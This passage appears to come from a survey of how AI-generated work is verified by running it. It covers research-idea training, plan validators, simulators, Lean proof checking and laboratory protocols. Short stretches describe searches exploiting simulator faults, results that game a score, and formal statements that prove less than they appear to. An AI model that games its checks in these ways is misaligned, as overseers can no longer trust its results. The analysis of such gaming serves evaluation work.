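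The executor's limits probably added to the preference for safe ideas. Early in training, ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often. The model's reasoning then became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which the executor was less able to implement.

The ideas also became less varied. At the start of pre-training, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes: replacing one standard normalisation step with another, or averaging the model's weights over time. By the last round, 119 of 128 were.

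*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as pass@k to calculate the chance that at least one of several research directions is good. The formula helps show how much such a collapse can lower that chance. Suppose 5 of 100 directions are good. The first round, with its two common changes and 77 other ideas, could cover at most 79 directions and would then almost certainly include a good one. The last round could cover at most 11, which gives a 45% chance. The formula assumes that every direction is equally likely to be good, so it overstates the loss if the directions the model proposes most often are better than average.

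Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results made no clear difference. A bonus for length stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating the wording of earlier ideas kept the ideas varied, but their effectiveness did not improve much more than in the original run. The team stopped these trials early, so a larger benefit could still have appeared later.

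### Rewarding the best result

Changing the objective is a more direct remedy. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, published in the same month, train a model on one problem at a time and care only about the best solution it finds. They replace the ordinary advantage with

advantage = e^(β × reward) / (group mean of e^(β × reward)) − 1

leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its original version. A larger β puts more weight on the highest rewards. With β = 200, in the imaginary group of 128, the exceptional idea would have an advantage of about +12.6, each ordinary idea +0.45 and each crash −1. A fixed β worked poorly across tasks, so the researchers adjust it automatically during training.

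Their method also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favouring good ones without ignoring the rest. They tested the method's parts separately on a contest to write the fastest GPU program for a given calculation. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Earlier solutions, training for average reward | 1,986 |
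| Earlier solutions, no training | 2,061 |
| New objective, always starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| Training for average reward, always starting from scratch | 5,329 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was barely better than independent attempts, much as in the experiments with research ideas. Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, and the new objective helped a great deal only when combined with reuse. Each figure is the best result from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The model wrote programs directly, so there was no executor that could misread an idea.

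Focusing on the highest rewards could itself reduce variety. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large β may make the model neglect promising directions that score poorly at first. It adds a bonus for parts of an answer that a second model found hard to predict, although text can be hard to predict without containing a new idea.

### Keeping the ideas varied

A more accurate reward does not necessarily prevent the collapse. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose software improvements, using a verifier that had learned from a repository's history which changes tend to succeed. They compared three verifiers that ranked pairs of changes correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. As verifier accuracy increased, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49.1% to 58.8% to 62.5%. A better verifier may identify the highest-scoring family more reliably,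 so training concentrates on it faster.

Measuring variety by wording can miss this. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18% to 29%. This may help explain why the earlier penalty for repeated wording had so little effect.

Zou and colleagues instead label each idea with its family of methods. They lower the rewards of families that usually score well and raise those of families that usually score badly, but don't change the reward for the best idea from each family in the group. Variants of a popular method then lose their built-in advantage, but the strongest variant can still compete. On a benchmark built from the nanoGPT leaderboard, the most common family made up 62.1% of ideas with ordinary training and 33.5% with this correction.

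They also had a coding agent carry out the ideas in Alibaba's recommendation system, where success meant reducing the loss:

| Source of ideas | Top-ranked idea succeeded | At least one of the top three succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| Trained model, no correction | 68% | 79% |
| Trained model with correction | 69% | 83% |

The large gap between the trained models and GPT-5.5 shows the value of training on the history of similar systems. The correction added only 1 and 4 percentage points, and the number of successes does not measure how good the best idea was. The training reward also came from the learned verifier, not from running the ideas. Neither this study nor the one on GPU programs repeats the original experiment with only the training objective changed, so it is uncertain whether either remedy would have improved the best research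 idea in that experiment.

Search can also maintain variety without training the model. Choi and colleagues' system groups ideas into research directions and uses some runs to test less explored directions or lower-ranked ideas. In one round of a task about selecting training data, the agent tried two ideas from the same direction. The highly ranked idea scored 0.119, while the low-ranked one scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far.

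After each run, their system also uses an AI auditor to check that the code matches the idea, which Si and colleagues' implementer never does. If the code does something different but still performs the task legitimately, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code, so that later rounds build on what the agent tested. It discards results that are trivial, don't address the task or exploit the scoring. On a task to speed up a standard language-model calculation, the full system scored 90.5%, compared with 87.6% without the auditor. The auditor is also a language model, so it can misread the code.

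## What do simulators and formal checkers establish?

The research ideas in the previous section were programs, so a computer could run them directly. Delivery plans and robot plans need trucks and robots, but an evaluator can instead run them in a simulator, a program that uses a model of the world to work out what each step would change. A pass shows only that the procedure works if that model is right.

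### Plan validators

The simplest simulators consist entirely of rules. Planning researchers usually write the rules in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). It describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Three of its actions are:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
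|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, give an example with three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B are on the table, and B has to end up on C. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, proposed this plan:

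1. Pick up C.
2. Stack C on A.
3. Stack B on C.
4. Stack A on B.

VAL, a widely used plan validator, starts from the initial state and checks each action's preconditions before applying its effects. Although the first three steps read like sensible instructions for building a tower, VAL stops at step 1, because picking up C requires C to be on the table and C is on A. Replacing step 1 with "unstack C from A" would only move the failure to step 3, since the hand never picked up B.

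The shortest correct plan is to pick up B and stack it on C. VAL would also accept a plan that first lifts C and puts it back, because it checks only whether every action is legal and the goal holds at the end, not whether the plan matches a reference plan.

Whether a legal plan works in the world depends on how well the rules describe the world. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot with one gripper that must swap two balls between two rooms. Without a battery in the model, six actions are enough: pick up the first ball, move, drop it, pick up the second, move back and drop that. In the paper's version, the robot needs charge to pick anything up. Moving charges the battery, while dropping a ball or lifting a heavy one drains it. The robot starts without charge, so the six-action plan fails at once, and the solution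 shown in the paper takes nine actions, including a trip back and forth just to recharge. VAL would correctly accept the six-action plan under the first set of rules and reject it under the second, but it can't determine which set describes the robot.

### Can language models now write valid plans?

PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark, supplied much of the early evidence that language models could not plan. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; since updated with newer models) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. It also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, so that words such as "truck" could not help. VAL checked all the plans.

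| Planner | Problems solved (of 360) | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planner was limited to 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor, and the language models needed far more computing power. Still, the claim that language models cannot plan is no longer true.

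La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% to 99% on four PlanBench tasks. GPT-5.4 scored only 7% to 49% on its own, but 90% to 100% when it translated the problem into PDDL and a conventional planner found the plan.

GPT-5-mini produced these scores by comparing each plan with a reference answer. VAL would have returned the same score every time, but GPT-5-mini's scores varied when it graded the same results three times. For GPT-5.4's own plans, they varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the task. With the conventional planner, they varied by 10 points on one task and not at all on the other three.

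Armony and colleagues used VAL to check plans that models generated for PlanBench-style problems between June and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid plans 54% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. Gemini's figure is surprisingly low, since it solved 68% of the harder problems in the other study. The wording of the problems may explain much of the difference. Across all eight models, 58% of plans were valid when the prompt used PDDL, but only 16% when it used plain English without an example. The scores would be lower if they counted the 5,479 of 16,000 expected plans that the researchers discarded because the model timed out, returned nothing or wrote something they could not parse.

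A validator can also show how a plan failed. In Armony and colleagues' tests, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action, although half of the models were small open ones. On a set of satellite-scheduling tasks, by contrast, 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans broke no rules, but only 39% reached the goal.

### Can a model replace the validator?

A model that judges a plan by reading it has to track what each action changes. Sarrof and colleagues analysed when a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn to do this for plans longer than those it trained on.

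One of their examples is a bag of coloured balls. Suppose one action can add a red ball only when the bag has none, and another can remove red only when the bag has some. A model can then tell whether the bag contains red by counting additions and removals. Counting fails if the rules also allow adding red when the bag already has some, and a removal takes out all the red balls. After two additions followed by one removal, the bag has no red balls, even though additions outnumber removals. The model has to find the last action that added or removed red instead, and the theory predicts that transformers won't reliably learn to do this in long plans. VAL avoids the problem by updating the state after every action.

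Models can also judge plans poorly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters whether answers to planning questions were valid. The models were right 50% of the time. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the activations contained some relevant information that the models' verdicts did not reflect.

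Sometimes a judge is the only practical option, because plans for agents that use software tools often have no complete set of rules for a validator to apply. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to compare such plans with a reference solution. A plan may differ from the reference as long as it is feasible and meets the task's constraints.

Asking a judge to imitate a validator can improve plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, check the preconditions of each action in its own plan and try again if it found a mistake (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*). The share of valid Blocksworld plans, as measured by VAL, rose from 49.8% to 89.3%.

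*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found that a looser form of criticism did little for similarly old models. An agent carried out one action at a time, and a second copy of the model reviewed each action using the history of the run. The agent attempted an illegal action in 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. The critic could not look up the current state, so it often had no better information than the agent.

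A judge can also work from a simulation's results. *PerceptTwin* (2026) builds a simulation of a robot's surroundings and gives the judge the state before and after the plan runs. The judge no longer has to predict the final state from the text, but it still has to decide whether that state is what the user wanted.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

Legal actions can still fail when a robot attempts them. In Blocksworld, any legal attempt to pick up a block succeeds, and dry runs of liquid-handling robots rely on similar assumptions about their commands. Simulators of physical systems are also designed to predict what the objects will do.

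In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) checked plans in a simulator before a cheap robot arm carried them out. The tasks were to put coloured blocks in a bin, place them beside each other or stack them. GPT-4o looked at a camera image and proposed three plans. A neural network trained on simulated scenes then predicted how the scene would change under each plan, and a second network scored the predicted result against the goal. If no plan scored high enough, GPT-4o could try again up to twice.

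| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct plan ranked first, simulated scenes | 96.5% |
| Correct plan ranked first, real scenes, raw camera images | 71.4% |
| Correct plan ranked first, real scenes, adjusted images | 97.6% |
| Executed plans that would work if every movement succeeded | 100% |
| Tasks the real robot completed | 83.3% (50 of 60) |

Real images lowered the network's accuracy because they looked different from its training images. Eze and Crick corrected for this by estimating where the blocks and camera were, then giving the network a computer-drawn picture of the same scene. They also used simulation to decide which plans were correct for the real scenes. The 97.6% therefore shows that the network could handle real images, but not that the plans worked on a real table.

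The last two rows of the table come from the physical robot. All ten failures happened because the arm fumbled a block while grasping or placing it. The simulation that produced the training data had no arm. Each block moved to its destination with a small random error and then settled, so the checker could not learn which blocks the arm would drop. Longer plans are also more likely to fail. Each movement succeeded 82.5% of the time, so if failures are independent, a plan with three movements succeeds about 0.825³ ≈ 56% of the time.

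GPT-4o alone completed 32 of the 60 tasks, and the system with the checker completed 18 more. Catching wrong plans can explain at most four of those 18, because 56 of GPT-4o's 60 plans were already correct. The other 14 or more came from the arm making fewer mistakes as it carried out the plans, even though both systems used the same arm and the same software to move it. The checker may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or the arm may have failed less often in those runs by chance.

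A poor simulator can make a checker's approval meaningless. When Eze and Crick replaced their network with an earlier design, the robot completed 59% of the tasks whose plans the checker approved and 67% of the tasks it attempted without approval.

### How a search finds a simulator's mistakes

In the robot study, each choice was among only three plans, which left little room to exploit errors in the simulator. A search through thousands of designs has many more chances to do so.

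Many physics simulators advance time in small steps and check for collisions at each one. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a small ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 cm between checks, so it can pass through a wall 2 cm thick without the simulator registering a collision. A person who needs the ball on the other side would probably plan a route around the wall, but a search that tries thousands of throws and keeps any that get the ball across will eventually throw it fast enough to go through. The search can exploit this fault without any information about it, because a throw through the wall scores as well as any other solution.

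Running the winning plan again with steps of 0.001 seconds would expose this fault, since the ball would move only 1 cm between checks. Engineers do something similar when they repeat a calculation of airflow or structural stress on a finer grid. If the answer changes a lot, the first grid was too coarse. But a finer grid won't reveal a cause of failure that is missing from the model, such as a weld weaker than the one in the model.

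Ordinary random errors also mislead a search, because the design with the highest score is usually one that the simulator has overrated. Suppose the true quality of designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and real differences in quality make up 1/1.25 = 80% of it. On average, the winner's true quality is therefore 80% as far above the mean as its score is.

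| Designs tried | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

The larger search still finds a better design, but overestimates it by about twice as much. The errors in this example are unrelated to the designs. A fault like the one in the wall is worse because the search can learn to trigger it every time, and the winning design may then be worthless in reality. Varying the simulated friction, weights and timing between runs makes it harder for a plan to depend on one particular error. The final candidates still need a real test, which should include enough of them that the project doesn't depend on the simulator's top-ranked design.

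### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof avoids the gap between simulation and reality, because its subject is already formal. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. What the kernel can't check is whether the theorem means what its readers think it means:

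```lean
theorem two_minus_three : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. Lean accepts this theorem. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. These include no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The proof is correct, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand what it proves.

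This distinction mattered in November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper for mathematicians to read.

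The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things it had to establish:

- **The statement is correct.** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
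- **The code proves that statement.** A library this large could redefine a familiar term somewhere, so that the final theorem only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. The community therefore put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Besides Lean's own kernel, several checkers written by other people in different programming languages accepted it. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all of them.

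The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on university computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. The check also showed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author declare anything an axiom, including the result they want to prove. Rubinstein ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but readers don't have to trust the agent because the scripts are public and anyone can rerun them.

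Only the first of the community's four points required people to interpret the mathematics. In words, Mathlib's statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no ordinary value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value at 1.

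Some mistakes in a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis are easier to detect than others. If the statement failed to exclude the trivial zero at −2, it would be false, and nobody could prove it from sound axioms. A statement that excludes too much is more dangerous. If it covered only numbers with a real part above 1, where zeta has no zeros, it would be true and easy to prove, and a proof checker would accept the proof, but the result would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

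One safeguard is to fix the formal statement before anyone has a proof, just as an evaluator fixes the criterion for an execution check beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof.

The release also proves a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Its formal statements came with the release, so they needed fresh scrutiny. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause and shows that a strict inequality in two of them excludes some zeros, including a column of zeros with real part 0. Rubinstein also explains why the formal theorems match the usual hypotheses.

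Certification established that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still want to understand why. Rubinstein began writing a readable account with help from AI systems, and by 22 November the draft was 265 pages long. It reduces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet fully prove any of them.

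## How are laboratory procedures graded by carrying them out?

Unlike a proof, which a proof checker can check from its text alone, a laboratory protocol never contains everything needed to carry it out. For example, the instruction "wash the magnetic beads twice, then remove the liquid" doesn't say how much liquid to use or how long each wash should last. A robot's pipette may not reach the bottom of the tube, and a person needs some practice to remove the liquid without losing the beads. An experienced biologist handles most of this without thinking, but a beginner or a robot may get it wrong, and then a protocol that reads well will fail.

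Laboratory runs take time and use up materials, so evaluators still often grade AI-written protocols by their text.

### Grading the text

*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to automate the grading of laboratory procedures. As with programs, comparing the wording with a reference text is unreliable, and one scientist may write a single line where another writes several paragraphs.

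GPT-4 translated 100 published protocols into pseudocode, an informal kind of program in which each step is a named action with its materials and settings. A laboratory scientist checked the translations line by line, and 41 needed corrections. The more serious errors were steps without enough detail to complete them and mixtures without a list of ingredients.

The model had to reconstruct the procedure from a short description of the experiment and a list of permitted actions. A program then counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it would take to turn the model's sequence of actions into the reference sequence, and divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is add, mix, heat, cool and the model swaps mixing and heating, two substitutions correct the order, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. This measure ignores quantities, which the team scored separately by their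 similarity to the reference text, so a wrong temperature can still score well if its text resembles the right one. The team also carried out one model-written protocol successfully, but one success is little evidence that the others would work.

More recent benchmarks use rubrics. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares published protocols with versions that scientists modified for their own experiments. In each of its 149 tasks, a model must help with such a change, and the rubric lists the effects on later steps that a good answer must address. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and some items count more than others.

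Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. On average, even the best of ten answers from Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the points. The models did worse on tasks that need tacit knowledge, which experts rarely write down, such as which of several possible fixes is most likely to work.

These rubrics have a better basis than most, because they reflect changes that scientists made during real work. But a model earns points for addressing the same issues as the scientist, and nobody carried out the models' answers. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results. The model that judged the answers was also one of the nine tested, although a second judge gave similar scores.

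Developers of laboratory robots also grade the text of protocols. For *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a robotic system for biology, experts confirmed scores for 376 protocols on a 100-point checklist. In two of the checklist's five categories, a single defect lowers the score by at most four points, even if it would ruin the experiment.

### From protocol to robot code

ProtoPilot is a system of AI agents that turns a request in ordinary language into an experiment on a laboratory robot. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, describe how it fills in the missing details one layer at a time:

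| Layer | What it settles | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Biological logic, order and timing of the steps, controls | Rubric |
| Manual operating procedure | Volumes, concentrations, containers, incubation conditions | Rubric |
| Device procedure | Which instrument does what | Rubric |
| Robot code | Position of every sample, commands in the robot maker's format | Rubric and three automatic tests |
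| Bench | Whether the experiment works | Measured results |

The steps come from Thoth, the model that Sun and colleagues trained to match the structure of published protocols. If a module of the operating procedure fails its rubric, the system sends only that module back for revision. It can also ask the user whether a material or instrument is available.

The code must pass all three automatic tests. It has to be valid Python, its settings have to match the device procedure, and the robot maker's software has to accept it. The code fails the last test if, for example, two items occupy the same place on the robot or a volume is outside the pipette's range.

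Jiang and colleagues tested 13 systems on 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology. They also gave each system's code a quality score. These are the results for five of the systems:

| System | Quality score (out of 100) | Passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 95.5 | 96.6% |
| LabScript-AI | 87.5 | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4 | 6.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 83.4 | 35.0% |

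The general-purpose models wrote code that scored fairly well on quality, but the robot usually couldn't run it. The quality score also poorly predicted which models would pass the gate most often. GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher than Grok-4.3 but passed about a sixth as often. These models passed up to 80% of the simplest tasks but less than 21% of the most complex ones, which have more details to get wrong.

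The main test used a robot from the Chinese manufacturer MGI. On another robot, the Opentrons OT-2, ProtoPilot passed 30 of 34 tasks (88.2%), while OpenTrons-AI, a system built for that robot, passed 11 (32.4%).

The team also had three scientists rank protocols from seven systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Individually, they ranked ProtoPilot first for 82%, 38% and 91% of the requests. Across the seven systems, the rubric scores correlated closely with the experts' rankings (0.93), which is evidence that the rubric agrees with expert readers. However, neither the scores nor the rankings were based on bench results.

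### What the bench tests added

The gate is only a dry run, so Jiang and colleagues also carried out four kinds of work with ProtoPilot. In the simplest, bacteria grew in all 96 wells where they should have and in none of the blanks. The system then built two plasmids (small rings of DNA) and 15 of 16 planned variants of them. For the sixteenth, the reaction that copies DNA produced almost nothing, a kind of failure that no dry run can detect.

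The hardest job was to assemble four pieces of DNA from short fragments and put them into bacteria. It failed twice. First, a copying reaction also made an unwanted product, so ProtoPilot redesigned the short DNA strands that start the reaction, and the next attempt made only the right product. Later, bacteria grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty, which made the growth on the other plates meaningless. ProtoPilot attributed this to an inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. The control plate stayed empty when the team used fresh plates and less liquid, but because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show which explanation was right.

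The measured success rate also depended on which test the team used. In a quick test for DNA of the right length, 93 of 96 bacterial colonies (97%) passed. The team then read the full sequence in 48 of those that passed, and only 29 (about 60%) were correct. That was enough for this purpose, since a biologist needs just one correct colony for each piece of DNA and every piece had several.

The bench work shows that ProtoPilot's procedures can succeed and that ProtoPilot can help repair those that fail. The work doesn't show how well the gate predicts success, because the team did not run the other systems' protocols at the bench. Some projects test even less of the procedure. For example, *ProtoAct* (2026), which also turns protocols into robot actions, tried selected movements on a real robot but did not run a complete laboratory workflow.

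### Why the best of many runs is overrated

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 had to improve a cloning procedure, whereas ProtoPilot had to make familiar kinds of procedure work. In cloning, scientists join a gene to a plasmid and get bacteria to take up the plasmid and copy it. The measure of success was how many bacterial colonies a fixed amount of DNA produced, compared with a standard method.

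GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the joining reaction in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. In all, they tested 44 variants once each, then retested the top eight more thoroughly. Many of the eight showed smaller gains than before, but one variant from the fifth round matched its original performance.

Some shrinkage is expected, for the same reason that a search overrates its best design in a simulator. Suppose all 44 variants are equally good and each measurement has a random, bell-shaped error. On average, the highest of the 44 results will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true value, and the top eight will average about 1.4 above it. When someone measures those eight again, the new errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average falls back to the true value.

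The problem gets worse when some procedures are less consistent than others. If half of the 44 variants have errors three times as large as the rest, the top result will nearly always come from the inconsistent half, even if no variant is better than any other. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in its project. Many high scorers belonged to one family of reactions that seemed very sensitive to small differences in the cells or handling. A single lucky result could get the whole family into the next round, and GPT-5 would then keep building on that family. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) is about the same kind of error in AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves.

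Measuring each variant four times halves the random error, which would lower the expected overestimate for the best of 44 from 2.2 to 1.1 times the original standard deviation, but it takes four times as many runs. The cloning team instead measured everything once and then repeated only the leaders, which usually takes fewer runs.

AI agents don't always make this choice well. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave agents a limited number of noisy measurements to find good proteins, in tests where the true values were known. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% of its measurements for retests and often chose its winner from a single reading. A statistical rule that retested one leading candidate each round, and devoted its last three rounds to its four best candidates, produced the best final choice on two of the test problems.

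### What survived in the cloning project

The cloning team confirmed its main results in three independent experiments. The best joining reaction gave 2.6 times as many correct colonies as the standard method. GPT-5 had also proposed 13 ways to change the next step, in which the bacteria take up the DNA, and the best of these gave a 36-fold gain. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold gain, somewhat less than the 94-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Most of the combined gain came from the simpler change, concentrating the cells before adding the DNA.

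GPT-5 had also explained that the new joining reaction should work because two added proteins help matching strands of DNA find each other. The team tested this explanation by leaving proteins out. With only one of the two, the reaction did worse than the standard method, which supports the idea that the two proteins work together. Running a procedure with a part removed can therefore test the explanation of why it should work, as well as whether it produces the promised result.

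In a separate test, a robot and human scientists both compared the best reaction from the first round with the standard method. The new reaction gave 2.13 times as many colonies as the standard method when the robot did the work and 2.39 times as many when people did. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies in total as the people did. It is therefore good enough for finding out which of these two procedures is better, but poorly suited to producing a lot of colonies.

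### Thirty thousand mixtures

In a larger project with GPT-5, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the model to a laboratory run almost entirely by robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's task was to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other ingredients. Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures, and the robots normally made each mixture four times.

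Before each run, a program checked that the design used available ingredients in volumes the machines could handle. The check was meant to stop what OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls "paper experiments", designs that look plausible but that the robots can't carry out. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail the check.

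Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and the only ingredients it added were two sugars. Like the reused pipette tip in a dry run, the error did not stop the robots from carrying out the design, but the plate produced no protein.

In the first three rounds, the team also used an AI judge, a second model that scored each design and its justification in the role of a senior scientist. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores, and the cost kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team used no judge. These results give no sign that the scores helped, though they aren't a clean test of the judge because the rounds differed in other ways.

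The executor also needed improvement. At first, repeated measurements of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. The team diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The $698 figure came from the earlier group's publication, so differences between the two laboratories could account for some of the gap. The team used the earlier group's prices, which makes the costs easier to compare.

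The ranking of the mixtures depended on the container. The robots screened them in plates with 384 tiny wells, and people then tested the most promising ones in 2-millilitre tubes:

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/l) | Yield in plates (g/l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent across containers | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest average yield in plates | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
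| Previous record | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |

The cheapest mixture looked barely better than the previous record in the plates, probably because oxygen reaches the liquid less easily there than in the tubes. A laboratory that wants to use one of these mixtures therefore has to know which container it will use. The yield also depends on the protein. When the team used one of the mixtures to make twelve other proteins, it could detect nine of them, and only six had high enough yields to show up in a standard test.

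It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the team switched to better DNA and cell extract at the same time. Michael Jewett, who led the group with the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested one of the most important savings, replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheaper relative, before it had access to the paper on the previous record. Measuring the yield shows how good a recipe is, but measuring GPT-5's contribution would take a comparison run without it.

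### When beginners carry out the work

In mid-2025, AI models were beating experts on many written tests of biology. The research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to find out whether the models would also help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial was meant to inform assessments of biological risk, so its five tasks represented skills that could be misused.

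The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks and no human teacher. Staff measured the samples without knowing which group they came from and compared the results with set thresholds. The team lowered one threshold after the trial, but before anyone knew how the groups had done.

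The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

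The trial therefore did not show that the models were useless. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. These rates were much too high, but their ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval. The trial was large enough for the success rates its designers expected, but too small for the lower rates that occurred.

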